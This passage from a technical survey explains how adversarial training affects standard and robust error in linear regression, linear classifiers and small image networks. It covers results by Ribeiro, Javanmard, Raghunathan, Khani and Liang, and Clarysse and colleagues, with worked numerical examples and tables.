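$$0<\varepsilon\le\bar\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n\,\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty},\qquad \hat\alpha\ \text{maximises}\ \alpha^\top y\ \text{subject to}\ \|X^\top\alpha\|\le1,$$

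and zero weights minimise it if and only if

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\|X^\top y\|}{\|y\|_1}.$$

Each entry $\hat\alpha_i$ of the vector $\hat\alpha$ measures how fast the norm of the exact fit changes with the target of example i. Suppose the model misses that target by a small amount r. This adds r to the example's error, but it shrinks the norm of the weights by $|\hat\alpha_i|r$, which reduces the attacker's damage on each of the n examples by $\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i|r$. Missing the target therefore lowers the total error under attack once $n\varepsilon|\hat\alpha_i|$ exceeds 1, and ε̄ is the budget at which this first happens for some example. With one example, $\hat\alpha$ = 1/5 and both thresholds are 5.

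A second example, with input (−4, 3) and target 5, separates them. Its input is perpendicular to (3, 4) and has the same length.

| ε | Prediction for target 10 | Prediction for target 5 | Length of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2.80 | 10 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 9.25 | 5 | 2.10 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 1.80 |
| 3.73 and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fitting the larger target requires most of the length of θ, so as the budget grows, the larger target loses its exact fit before the smaller one does. Examples generally reach the break-even point at different budgets, so there is a range of budgets in which the weights shrink without vanishing. If both targets were 10, the two thresholds would coincide again, at 3.54.

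In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 Gaussian features, Ribeiro and colleagues saw the training error drop abruptly to zero as ε fell below ε̄. Under ridge regression and the lasso, it approached zero only as λ approached zero. With the number of examples fixed at 60, ε̄ rose as they added features. In high dimensions, training with a modest attack budget may therefore produce the same model as a minimum-norm fit without any attack.

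### Variance saved, bias added

Whether smaller weights predict better depends on how much noise the original weights contain. Take the linear model of the previous section, with noise variance σ² and squared signal length V² per dimension. With n above d, ordinary least squares finds the true weights plus an error caused by noise in the targets. Multiplying its weights by a factor a gives the standard risk

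$$SR=\sigma^2+(1-a)^2V^2+a^2\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d}.$$

The second term is the bias that shrinkage adds. The third is the variance, which shrinkage reduces. For σ = V = 1 the risks are:

| n/d | No shrinkage | Weights shrunk by 10% | Weights shrunk by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.111 | 1.100 | 1.278 |
| 64 | 1.016 | 1.023 | 1.254 |

With two examples per dimension, halving the weights removes half of the avoidable risk. With 64 examples per dimension, there is so little variance left to remove that shrinking the weights by even 10% increases the risk.

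Adversarial training doesn't shrink all directions equally, but the same balance governs it. Javanmard and colleagues derived its exact standard risk in the proportional regime, as the solution of an optimisation problem in five scalar variables. For n above d and a small training budget the result simplifies. Writing κ for n/d,

$$SR=\sigma^2\frac{\kappa}{\kappa-1}-2\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\frac{\sigma^3\kappa^{3/2}}{(\kappa-1)^2\sqrt{\sigma^2+V^2(\kappa-1)}}\;\varepsilon_{tr}+O(\varepsilon_{tr}^2).$$

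The coefficient of ε_tr is negative, so whenever the targets are noisy, a small enough budget lowers the standard risk, however many examples there are. The gain soon becomes negligible as n/d grows. With σ = V = 1, a budget of 0.01 lowers the risk by about 0.032 at n/d = 2, by 0.002 at n/d = 10 and by 0.0003 at n/d = 64. Larger budgets do harm, and the harm begins at a smaller budget when data are plentiful. At n/d = 10, Javanmard and colleagues found that it begins at about 0.15. If the budget stays at 0.5 while the data grow without limit, adversarial training converges to the minimiser of adversarial risk found in the previous section, whose standard risk is 1.23, compared with 1.00 for least squares.

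Robust training can reduce standard risk much more when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The minimum-norm exact fit has standard risk σ²/(1 − n/d) + V²(1 − n/d), which is 10.1 at n/d = 0.9, while a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 2. Javanmard and colleagues plotted the risk for ratios from 0.6 to 0.9 and found that it fell as the training budget rose from small to moderate values, most steeply near n = d. Simulations averaged over 100 random draws matched these results.

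With a finite sample, the solution and its risk do not change while ε is below the threshold ε̄. For Gaussian inputs, ε̄ falls to zero as n and d grow together, so the limiting curves start falling immediately. The threshold shrinks slowly, only about as fast as 1/√(log n).

Javanmard and colleagues also checked how well the exact formulas describe problems of ordinary size. They set d = 1,000 and σ = V = 1, and trained on 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 examples (4, 16 and 64 times d) with a range of training budgets and a test budget of 0.5. The standard and adversarial risks of the trained models were close to the predicted curves.

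The same mechanism could explain why adversarial training lowered standard error on MNIST when there were few training examples, as reported in the opening section. This is only an analogy, because those experiments used neural network classifiers, not linear regression models.

### The moving peak of double descent

As a model gets more dimensions for the same number of examples, the standard risk of ordinary least squares rises and then falls. With σ = V = 1, it is 2 at d/n = 0.5 and 10 at d/n = 0.9, and it grows without bound as d approaches n. Beyond that point, the risk of the minimum-norm fit falls, to about 2.05 at d/n = 5. Statisticians call this pattern double descent because in many models the risk also falls at first, before it climbs to the peak.

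The peak comes from directions in which the training inputs barely vary. When n and d are nearly equal, there are always some of these directions, and fitting the noisy targets exactly requires very large weights along them. Penalizing large weights keeps them smaller.

Javanmard and colleagues plotted the risk for training budgets of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. At small budgets the risk peaked near d = n, and the peak moved to higher d/n as the budget increased. Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold, ε̄, may explain this. A model trained with budget ε fits its data exactly only if ε̄ is at least ε, and ε̄ rises with d/n, so a larger budget means that exact fitting starts at a higher d/n. At a given d/n, increasing the budget can therefore move a model either away from the peak or towards it. In this regression problem, the risk is still lowest where examples outnumber dimensions.

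### A budget for accuracy and a budget for defence

Someone who uses adversarial training only to improve accuracy on unperturbed data can choose ε freely, and should reduce it as the sample size grows. Choosing ε is easier than choosing the lasso's λ, which must be proportional to the usually unknown size of the noise. The adversarial loss multiplies the norm by the average size of the residuals, which already reflects the noise, so ε doesn't need to be scaled to it.

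Ribeiro and colleagues made this precise in 2023 for ℓ∞ training. Let e be the vector of noise in the training targets and θ₀ the true weights. If

$$\varepsilon>3\,\frac{\|X^\top e\|_\infty}{\|e\|_1},$$

then the average squared difference between the predictions and the true noiseless values, measured at the training inputs, is at most

$$8\varepsilon\|\theta_0\|_1\Big(\tfrac1n\|e\|_1+10\,\varepsilon\|\theta_0\|_1\Big).$$

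Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the condition, so the required budget stays the same. For Gaussian noise and features no larger than M, a budget proportional to M√(log d / n) suffices with high probability. Quadrupling the number of examples halves this budget, while raising the dimension from a thousand to a million increases it by only about 40%. Once n is large, the budget exceeds ε̄, so training with it shrinks the weights and does not fit the noise exactly.

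They tested the idea on wheat genetics, predicting a plant trait from genetic markers. With 1,000 markers, well-tuned ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso both had clearly lower test error than the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, and the three errors converged as the number of markers grew. In a separate test, they set the adversarial budget by replacing the unknown noise in its formula with random numbers. This did about as well as a lasso whose λ they tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data to compare candidate values.

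Later work supports the choice. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) finds ℓ∞ adversarial training statistically optimal in high-dimensional linear regression. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) extended the method to nonlinear functions using kernels, which turn the input into a long, possibly infinite list of features for a linear model. Their attacker perturbs these features instead of the input, so the loss still has a closed form. With a default budget proportional to 1/√n, set without knowing the noise, the method often performed about as well as kernel ridge regression tuned by cross-validation.

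A defender cannot choose ε so freely. An attacker who can change inputs by 0.5 can still do so after the defender collects more data, so a training budget that falls with 1/√n soon offers little protection. One of the error bounds in the 2025 paper contains the terms 4σεR + 10ε²R², where σ is now the size of the noise and R the norm of the true function. These terms vanish as n grows if ε falls with 1/√n, but remain if ε is fixed. An upper bound cannot prove that the error remains too, but the exact formulas of Javanmard and colleagues show that it does for Gaussian linear regression.

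### Noise, covariance and mismatched norms

The gain in standard risk depends on noise in the targets. Without noise and with n < d, the minimum-norm fit is the projection of θ₀ onto the span of the training inputs. The ℓ2 adversarial solution also lies in that span, where no vector is closer to θ₀ than the projection. With independent standard normal features, adversarial training can therefore match the minimum-norm fit's standard risk but not improve on it.

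Javanmard and colleagues also assume that all features are independent and have equal variance. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, allows Gaussian inputs with any covariance and tracks the risk during training by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each new example. For least squares under ℓ2 attacks, the risk evolves, up to constant factors that do not depend on d, like that of ordinary training with a ridge penalty whose strength changes over time. If training converges, it reaches the solution of a ridge regression. The ratio between the length of the weight vector and the square root of the standard risk determines the penalty, which is strongest when the errors are large and the weights are small. The analysis uses each example only once, so it does not cover exact fitting of a fixed training set.

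For attacks in any norm, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, found a simple rule that comes within a constant factor of the lowest adversarial risk when the distribution is known. It chooses the weights that minimise

$$(\theta-\theta_0)^\top\Sigma(\theta-\theta_0)+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_*^2,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Under ℓ2 attacks this is ridge regression with penalty ε². In the example with σ = V = 1 and ε = 0.5, it multiplies the true weights by 0.8, where the exact minimiser of adversarial risk multiplies them by 0.52. The adversarial risk is 1.85 instead of 1.76, about 5% higher, but the standard risk is only 1.04 instead of 1.23. Much of the accuracy that exact adversarial training gives up here buys very little robustness.

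All these results assume that the attacker uses the same norm in training and testing. If the norms differ, training may shrink the wrong quantity. Weights spread evenly over d features have an ℓ1 norm √d times their ℓ2 norm, so a small ℓ2 norm offers little protection against an ℓ∞ attacker. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the gap between adversarial and standard risk for the minimum ℓ2-norm fit under ℓ∞ attacks, and their bound grows with √d. Extra features can therefore make such a model more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks even though they make it more robust to ℓ2 attacks.

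Training against ℓ∞ attacks also covers ℓ2 attacks of the same radius, since no entry of a perturbation can exceed its ℓ2 norm. But it penalizes the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients, which suits problems where a few features matter and can greatly reduce accuracy where the signal is spread over many. On the wheat data with many markers, the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm predicted better than the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

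## How fitting perturbed points can raise standard error when data are few

The losses of accuracy described so far came from attacks that change the right answer. In the regression problems above, moving an input by δ changes its true output by θ₀ᵀδ, but adversarial training keeps the old target. In 2019 Raghunathan and colleagues showed that fitting perturbed points can raise the standard risk even when every perturbation is consistent, the targets contain no noise, and the true function is perfectly robust. Each perturbed point is then a correct extra example. In 2020 they worked out exactly when fitting such points raises the standard risk in linear regression.

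### A correct example that makes the model worse

This example has three uncorrelated features with mean zero and true weights θ₀ = (1, 0, 1). The first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 10. As in the opening section's example, the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Its target is 1, so the minimum-norm fit is (0, 0, 1). The fit is wrong only in the first weight, by 1, so the standard risk is 1.

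Now let an attacker move the input to (1, 1, 0). Its true output is still 1, so the perturbation is consistent. A model that fits both points must keep the third weight at 1 and have first and second weights that add up to 1. The shortest such solution is (0.5, 0.5, 1), with standard risk

$$0.5^2\cdot 1+0.5^2\cdot 10=2.75 .$$

The squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones fell from 1 to 0.5. But the standard risk multiplies each squared error by the variance of its feature, and the extra point introduced an error on the feature that varies most. The minimum-norm rule does not take these variances into account. If both features had variance 1, the same point would lower the risk to 0.5. It raises the risk only when the second variance is more than three times the first.

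A smaller perturbation does not reduce the harm. The input (0.01, 0.01, 0.99) also has true output 1, and fitting it exactly again forces the first two weights to add up to 1. (For small perturbations the new weights have a higher adversarial risk as well, a kind of harm that the next section takes up.)

Raghunathan and colleagues give a formula for any number of added points. Split the error of the original fit, $\theta_0-\hat\theta_{std}$, into a part v that the added points correct and a perpendicular part w that remains. The standard risk then falls by

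$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v,$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The first term is never negative, but the second can be. In the example v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, and the risk rises by 1.75. The original weight on the second feature was right only because v and w cancelled there. Correcting v alone exposed the error in w.

### When added points are safe

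Any one of these conditions guarantees that correct added points do not raise the standard risk:

- The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The minimum-norm rule then measures errors in the same way as the standard risk, and the second term of the formula is zero.
- The original and added inputs together span the whole input space. They then determine every weight, so w is zero.
- There is one added point, and the part of it that lies outside the span of the training inputs is an eigenvector of Σ.

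A point close to an eigenvector can also be safe. Moving the training input to (1, 1/3, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0) gives the weights (0.9, 0.3, 1) and a risk of 0.91, slightly below the original 1. If the variances are unequal, however, some combination of training inputs, added points and true weights will raise the risk. A large rise also requires the true weights to be much longer than the fitted ones, which means the true function is more complex than it appears from the data.

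The second condition explains why the harm occurs only in small samples. Once the data determine all the weights, consistent perturbations can only help. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) analyses that case for linear regression. Requiring equal predictions on an input and its perturbed versions removes one dimension from the problem for each independent direction in which the perturbations move the inputs, leaving fewer weights to estimate.

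Fitting perturbed points can also raise standard error when the fit minimizes the ℓ1 norm instead of the ℓ2 norm. In another construction by Raghunathan and colleagues, almost every input is (1.5, 1, 0), a few are (1.5, 0, 1), and (0, 1, 1.5) is rarer still. The true weights (1, 1, 1) give all of them the output 2.5, and the attacker may replace the first input with the last. If the training set contains only the common input, the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (1.67, 0, 0), which also predicts (1.5, 0, 1) correctly. Fitting the perturbed input as well gives (0, 2.5, 0), which predicts 0 for (1.5, 0, 1). They extend this to high dimensions by repeating the three numbers many times and making the two unusual inputs rarer as the dimension grows. The ratio of the standard risk with the perturbed inputs to the standard risk without them then grows in proportion to d, although n/d stays fixed.

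### The staircase simulation

In the first demonstration, from 2019, inputs are usually whole numbers and occasionally lie a small distance ε to either side of one. The true function rounds each input to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase and the perturbations never change its output. Raghunathan and colleagues fitted cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of joined cubic pieces, with a penalty on curvature. A spline is a linear model in a longer list of features, so the argument above applies.

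A straight line passes through the centre of every step and has no curvature. Standard training on a small sample finds roughly this line, which is wrong only on the rare inputs beside the whole numbers. Robust training must also fit the perturbed points, so it bends the curve into steps wherever there are data. Beyond the data, the curve becomes inaccurate. Suppose the training inputs cover only steps 0 to 4 and the curve must be flat across each of them. The continuation with the least curvature stays at 4 beyond them, so its squared error at input 9 is 25, while the straight line is exactly right there.

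With 40 training examples, the robust curve had a higher standard risk than the standard curve. The gap shrank as the sample grew and then reversed. With 25,000 examples, the training set contained every step. Robust training then came closer to the true function because it also learned the right values beside the whole numbers, where examples were scarce. Raghunathan and colleagues tuned the curvature penalty separately for each method and sample size, so poor tuning does not explain the pattern. Adding random perturbations instead of the worst ones caused a similar rise in standard risk on small samples.

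Standard error rises only when the true function is more complex than a straight line. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true function constant and kept the noise in the targets, robust training gave lower standard error than standard training at every sample size. Forcing equal outputs at neighbouring inputs averaged out some of the noise, and the simplest robust curve matched the true function.

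Both training problems are convex, so a failure to find the minimum cannot explain the staircase results either. Such a failure sometimes does explain lower accuracy in neural networks. Tsipras and colleagues reported that adversarial training lowered accuracy on MNIST, but Raghunathan and colleagues traced the drop to a network that had not converged. The drop disappeared when training started from different initial weights.

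The CIFAR-10 gap reported in the opening section narrows as the training set grows from 1,250 to 50,000 images, which fits the staircase pattern. But with about 100 images, adversarial training was sometimes slightly more accurate than standard training, which the staircase pattern does not predict.

### Robust self-training

The standard model in these examples predicts well on typical inputs, and the robust one loses accuracy by departing from it where there are no labels. Robust self-training uses unlabelled inputs to limit that departure. It trains a standard model on the labelled examples and uses that model's predictions as labels for the unlabelled inputs (pseudo-labels). It then trains a second model robustly on both sets. Several groups proposed the method in 2019 to lower robust error, and Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression it also keeps robust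 training from raising the standard risk.

Their version considers only weights that fit every labelled example and give the same output under every allowed perturbation. Among these it chooses the weights that minimise

$$(\theta-\hat\theta_{std})^\top\Sigma(\theta-\hat\theta_{std}),$$

which is the average squared disagreement with the standard model on new inputs. The proof can be put geometrically. Replacing $\hat\theta_{std}$ by θ₀ in this expression gives the standard risk, so both quantities are squared distances on the same scale. The permitted weights form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and θ₀ lies in it because the true function fits the data and is robust. The chosen weights $\hat\theta_{rst}$ are the point of that plane closest to $\hat\theta_{std}$, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

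$$SR(\hat\theta_{std})=SR(\hat\theta_{rst})+\text{average squared disagreement}.$$

The standard risk therefore cannot rise, and it falls whenever the two models' outputs differ. The adversarial risk equals the standard risk because no allowed perturbation changes the output.

In the three-feature example, the first two weights must still add up to 1, but a change in the second now carries ten times the penalty of an equal change in the first. The solution is (10/11, 1/11, 1), with a standard risk of 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard fit and 2.75 for the minimum-norm fit to both points. The unlabelled inputs show how much each feature varies, which the minimum-norm rule does not use, but they contain no new information about the targets.

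On the staircase, 1,000 unlabelled inputs were enough to bring the standard risk close to that of standard training, and the adversarial risk fell below that of both other methods.

The CIFAR-10 results date from 2020. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled photographs, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a PGD attack.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
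| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training recovered a little over half of the standard accuracy that each robust method had lost. The fairest comparison is with standard self-training, which uses the same photographs and is still 4.6 points more accurate than robust self-training with adversarial training. At a budget of 2/255, with a smaller network, robust self-training reached 95.2% standard accuracy, against 94.6% for standard training and 92.7% for adversarial training, although the standard network had no unlabelled images. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data would remove all of the loss.

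### The same effect with spurious features

Perturbing pixels is one way to make a model ignore something, and removing a feature is another. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, applied the minimum-norm argument to features a model should not rely on, such as the identity terms in a comment when the task is to detect abuse. Even if such a feature adds no information, its presence changes which exact fit has the smallest norm, and removing it can worsen the weights that the data don't determine.

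The experiments used neural networks on two image tasks, each with 1,000 labelled examples, and logistic regression on 500 labelled online comments. In Double-MNIST, the model classifies one handwritten digit and also receives the label of a neighbouring digit, which matches the first digit's label 90% of the time. In CelebA, the model predicts from a photograph whether a celebrity is wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they are wearing earrings.

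| Task | Uses the feature | Ignores it | Ignores it, with robust self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-MNIST | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| CelebA | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Toxic comments | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Average accuracy falls only slightly, but accuracy for some groups changes a lot. On CelebA, ignoring earrings raised accuracy from 33% to 59% for people who wore earrings without lipstick, and lowered it from 95% to 84% for people who wore both. On Double-MNIST, the gap between the two models shrank with more training data, as the theory predicts.

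Robust self-training recovered only about half of the accuracy lost on the comments. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another, so swapping the identity term can change the correct label. Unlabelled data cannot recover the accuracy lost this way.

### What changes in deep networks

Image perturbations may also fail to be consistent. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that an attack can change the probabilities of the true labels while training keeps the assigned label, which in effect adds label noise. Some attacks within the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit change which class people see in the image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and finds that people also misclassify much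 of the attacked data the network gets wrong.

The guarantee for robust self-training also assumes fixed features, an exact fit to the labels, outputs that stay constant under every allowed perturbation, and enough unlabelled inputs to know their distribution. Networks do not meet these conditions. They learn their own features, and in practice training minimises a weighted sum of losses, which permits some disagreement with the labels and some sensitivity to attack.

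Even where the guarantee holds, it ensures only that the new model is no worse than the one that supplied the pseudo-labels, which helps little if that first model is poor. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) found that raising the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 30% to about 50% cut standard accuracy by around 30% and robustness by around 20%. It proposes producing the pseudo-labels with stronger semi-supervised methods, which already use unlabelled images when training the first model.

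However, a more accurate first model is not always the better choice. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2023) analyses a similar two-stage method with noisy targets and ℓ2 attacks that change the true output. The first stage is ridge regression, and the second trains adversarially on unlimited inputs labelled by the first model. In simulations with 50 labelled examples and 200 features, the ridge penalty with the lowest adversarial risk was about 1 at ε = 0.3 and about 3 at ε = 0.5, while the penalty with the best accuracy without an attack was close to zero. When features are independent and have equal variance, the second stage can only shrink the first model's weights, not change their direction. It therefore reduces the damage from weights that are too large but leaves errors in their direction, so the first stage has to be tuned for the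 final model's adversarial risk.

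## When adversarial training raises robust error as well

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that when data are few, adversarial training can raise standard error even if every perturbation is consistent. Clarysse and colleagues proved that robust error can rise too. In their setting, a linear classifier trained on attacked examples makes more mistakes under attack than one trained on the original examples, even though training and testing use the same kind of attack.

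Directed attacks cause this rise in robust error. They weaken the features that determine the class without changing the class itself. For example, a sticker can cover part of the text on a stop sign, or a slow shutter can blur a flying bird. People usually notice such changes but still recognise the object. An ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack instead depends on the weights of the model being attacked and may barely change the informative features. Clarysse and colleagues call an attack directed if it produces nearly the same perturbation against any model with low standard error as it would against the true classifier.

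### One signal feature and many noise features

In the theoretical model, the two classes are equally common. The first feature, the signal, equals r/2 for class +1 and −r/2 for class −1, so r is the distance between the classes. The other d − 1 features are normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, independent of each other and of the label. The training set has n examples, where n < d − 1.

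The attacker may change the signal feature by up to ε but may not change the noise. If ε is below r/2, the signal keeps its sign and the perturbation is consistent. A rule that uses only the signal's sign therefore has zero standard error and zero robust error. Since the labels contain no mistakes and accuracy and robustness do not conflict, any harm must come from having too few examples.

The learner is a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)). When a linear rule can separate the training examples, the weights keep growing, but their direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, the unit-length weight vector that maximizes the smallest margin on the training set. Adversarial training converges in the same way to the weight vector that maximizes the smallest margin after the attack.

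### What the attack does to the weights

Let a be the weight on the signal, and write the weights on the noise features as b times a unit vector u, with a² + b² = 1. The signal adds a·r/2 to the margin of every training example. The noise can add to it as well. Because there are more noise features than examples, some direction u separates the two classes of training examples using noise alone. Let γ be the largest margin that any such direction achieves, which we can call the noise margin. The maximum-margin classifier uses that direction, and its smallest margin is

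$$a\,\frac r2+b\,\gamma ,$$

which is largest when a and b are in the ratio r/2 to γ.

An attack with budget ε_tr lowers the signal of every training example by ε_tr. All the points move the same distance towards the true boundary, and their noise features stay where they were. Adversarial training is therefore ordinary maximum-margin training on the shifted points, and its weights are proportional to

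$$\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{tr},\ \ \gamma u\Big).$$

Both γ and u depend only on the noise features, which the attack does not change. A larger training budget reduces the signal weight but not the noise weight. If ε_tr reaches r/2, the signal weight is zero and the classifier does no better than chance.

On a new example the noise no longer agrees with the label. Its projection onto u is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With Z for a standard normal variable, the margin under a test attack of size ε_te is, up to a constant factor,

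$$\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{tr}\Big)\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon_{te}\Big)+\sigma\gamma Z ,$$

and the robust error is the probability that this is negative:

$$\mathrm{Err}(\varepsilon_{tr};\varepsilon_{te})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{tr})(r/2-\varepsilon_{te})}{\sigma\gamma}\right).$$

The error rises strictly with ε_tr for every test budget below r/2, including zero, so training with ε_tr = 0 gives the lowest error against any directed attack in that range.

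### Two per cent or thirty

With r = 12, d = 1,000, n = 50, σ = 1 and a test budget of 4.5, the noise margin is about 4.4, and the attack reduces the signal from 6 to 1.5.

After standard training, the signal weight is 6 and the noise weight 4.4. The margin under attack is 6·1.5 + 4.4Z = 9 + 4.4Z, which is negative when Z falls below −2.05, or about 2% of the time. After adversarial training at ε_tr = 4.5, the signal weight is only 1.5, so the margin under attack is 2.25 + 4.4Z, which is negative when Z falls below −0.51, or about 30% of the time.

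| ε_tr | Signal weight (noise weight 4.4) | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | below 0.01% | 2% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | below 0.01% | 6% | 6% |
| 3 | 3 | below 0.01% | 15% | 15% |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 2% | 30% | 30% |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 32% | 43% |

Adversarial training achieves its goal on the training set. With unit-length weights, the smallest margin under attack is about 3.8 after standard training and 4.6 after adversarial training. But most of the 4.6 comes from noise that happens to agree with the labels of the 50 training examples. The attack makes the signal less useful for predicting labels during training, so the classifier relies more on chance patterns that will not recur in new data.

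### The theorem and its lower bound

The theorem of Clarysse and colleagues has two parts, both for n below d − 1 and ε_te below r/2. The first is the exact formula for the robust error, which they write as

$$\mathrm{Err}=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r/2-\varepsilon_{tr}}{\tilde\varphi}\right),\qquad \tilde\varphi=\frac{\sigma\gamma}{r/2-\varepsilon_{te}} .$$

The second part removes γ, which depends on the particular training set. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the draw of the training examples, $\tilde\varphi$ lies between the two values

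$$\varphi_{\min},\ \varphi_{\max}=\frac{\sigma}{r/2-\varepsilon_{te}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}\ \mp\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln(2/\rho)}{n}}\Big)\right),$$

and adversarial training raises the robust error by at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r/2}{\varphi_{\min}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{r/2-\min\{\varepsilon_{tr},\tilde\varepsilon\}}{\varphi_{\min}}\right),\qquad \tilde\varepsilon=\frac r2-\frac{\varphi_{\max}}{\sqrt2}.$$

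The limits on γ come from known bounds on the largest and smallest singular values of a random Gaussian matrix. In the example, at 95% probability, they place γ between 3.1 and 5.9, and the guaranteed rise is about 9 points. The actual rise is about 28 points, so the bound is safe but loose here. (The proof leaves a factor of 2 out of the exponent of the normal density. With the factor restored, the argument supports only the smaller cap r/2 − φ_max in place of $\tilde\varepsilon$, and the guaranteed rise drops to about 3 points. The exact formula does not depend on this step.)

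Simulations matched the theory. Clarysse and colleagues drew five training sets with r = 12, d = 1,000 and n = 50, trained on each with perturbation budgets from 1 to 5, and measured the error on a million new examples. They could compute the worst perturbation exactly, so a weak attack could not have distorted the results. Training approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly, and some runs took ten million passes through the data.

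### Why the harm peaks at an intermediate sample size

The number of dimensions enters the formula only through the noise margin, which is close to σ√(d/n − 1) in large samples with several dimensions per example. More noise features give more ways to separate the training examples by accident. With r = 12, σ = 1 and both budgets at 4.5, the robust errors are:

| d/n | Noise margin | Standard training | Adversarial training | Gap in points |
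|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | below 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.0 | below 0.1% | 13% | 13 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 2% | 30% | 28 |
| 100 | 10 | 18% | 41% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 39% | 47% | 8 |

The gap is widest, at about 29 points, near d/n = 28. With more examples per dimension, both classifiers learn the signal more easily. With fewer, standard training fails too, and both errors approach 50% because neither classifier can do worse than guessing. Clarysse and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in simulations with 10,000 dimensions and between 50 and 10,000 examples.

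The harm also ends once n exceeds roughly 2d. Beyond that point, a linear rule can no longer separate examples whose labels are unrelated to the inputs, so any weight on the noise lowers the margin of at least one training example. The maximum-margin classifier then puts all its weight on the signal, whether or not training includes an attack, and makes no errors.

### Standard error against susceptibility

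According to Clarysse and colleagues, training on directed attacks can raise robust error because it increases standard error by more than it reduces susceptibility, the tendency of predictions to change under attack. In their linear model, robust error is at least standard error plus half the susceptibility, so it can be low only if both are low.

The worked example does not fit this account, because susceptibility rises from 2% to 30% while standard error rises only to 2%. A smaller signal weight lowers susceptibility because the attack changes the score by less. But it also raises susceptibility, because the signal contributes less to the score and noise leaves more examples close to the decision boundary. The second effect is larger when the classifier is accurate to begin with.

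The exchange they describe appears in harder problems. Their appendix has a case with r = 6 and a test budget of 2.5, again with 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions. With a noise margin of 4.4, the formulas give:

| ε_tr | Standard error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 9% | 40% | 41% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| 2.5 | 37% | 21% | 48% |

As the budget grows, susceptibility rises slightly and then drops steeply, as Clarysse and colleagues also found in simulations. Between budgets of 1 and 2.5, susceptibility falls by 19 points while standard error rises by 28. Robust error keeps rising because many of the predictions that attacks no longer change are wrong.

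### Masks on CIFAR-10

The image experiments test whether the same happens in neural networks, for which no such formula exists. In the first experiment, the attacker may black out one square of 2×2 pixels anywhere in a CIFAR-10 image, a crude model of a sticker or other obstruction. The square covers 4 of 1,024 pixels, and people can still classify the images easily. Clarysse and colleagues trained networks on random subsets with equal numbers of images from each class. At test time they tried every position of the square, so the reported robust errors are exact for the test images.

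With few training images, adversarial training gave the higher robust error, and with many it gave the lower one. For subsets of 500 images, the 2022 preprint lists four network designs, two from the ResNet family and two from the VGG family:

| Network | Standard error, standard → adversarial training | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% → 52% | 50% → 40% | 64% → 66% |
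| ResNet50 | 45% → 53% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% → 48% | 43% → 34% | 55% → 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% → 50% | 48% → 42% | 60% → 65% |

Standard error rose by 8 or 9 points in every network. Susceptibility fell in every network, as it does in the harder linear problem, but it includes images that the network gets wrong even without a mask. The VGG11 network became 9 points less susceptible, yet its boundary error (robust error minus standard error) stayed at 15%, so a mask could still overturn correct predictions on the same share of images.

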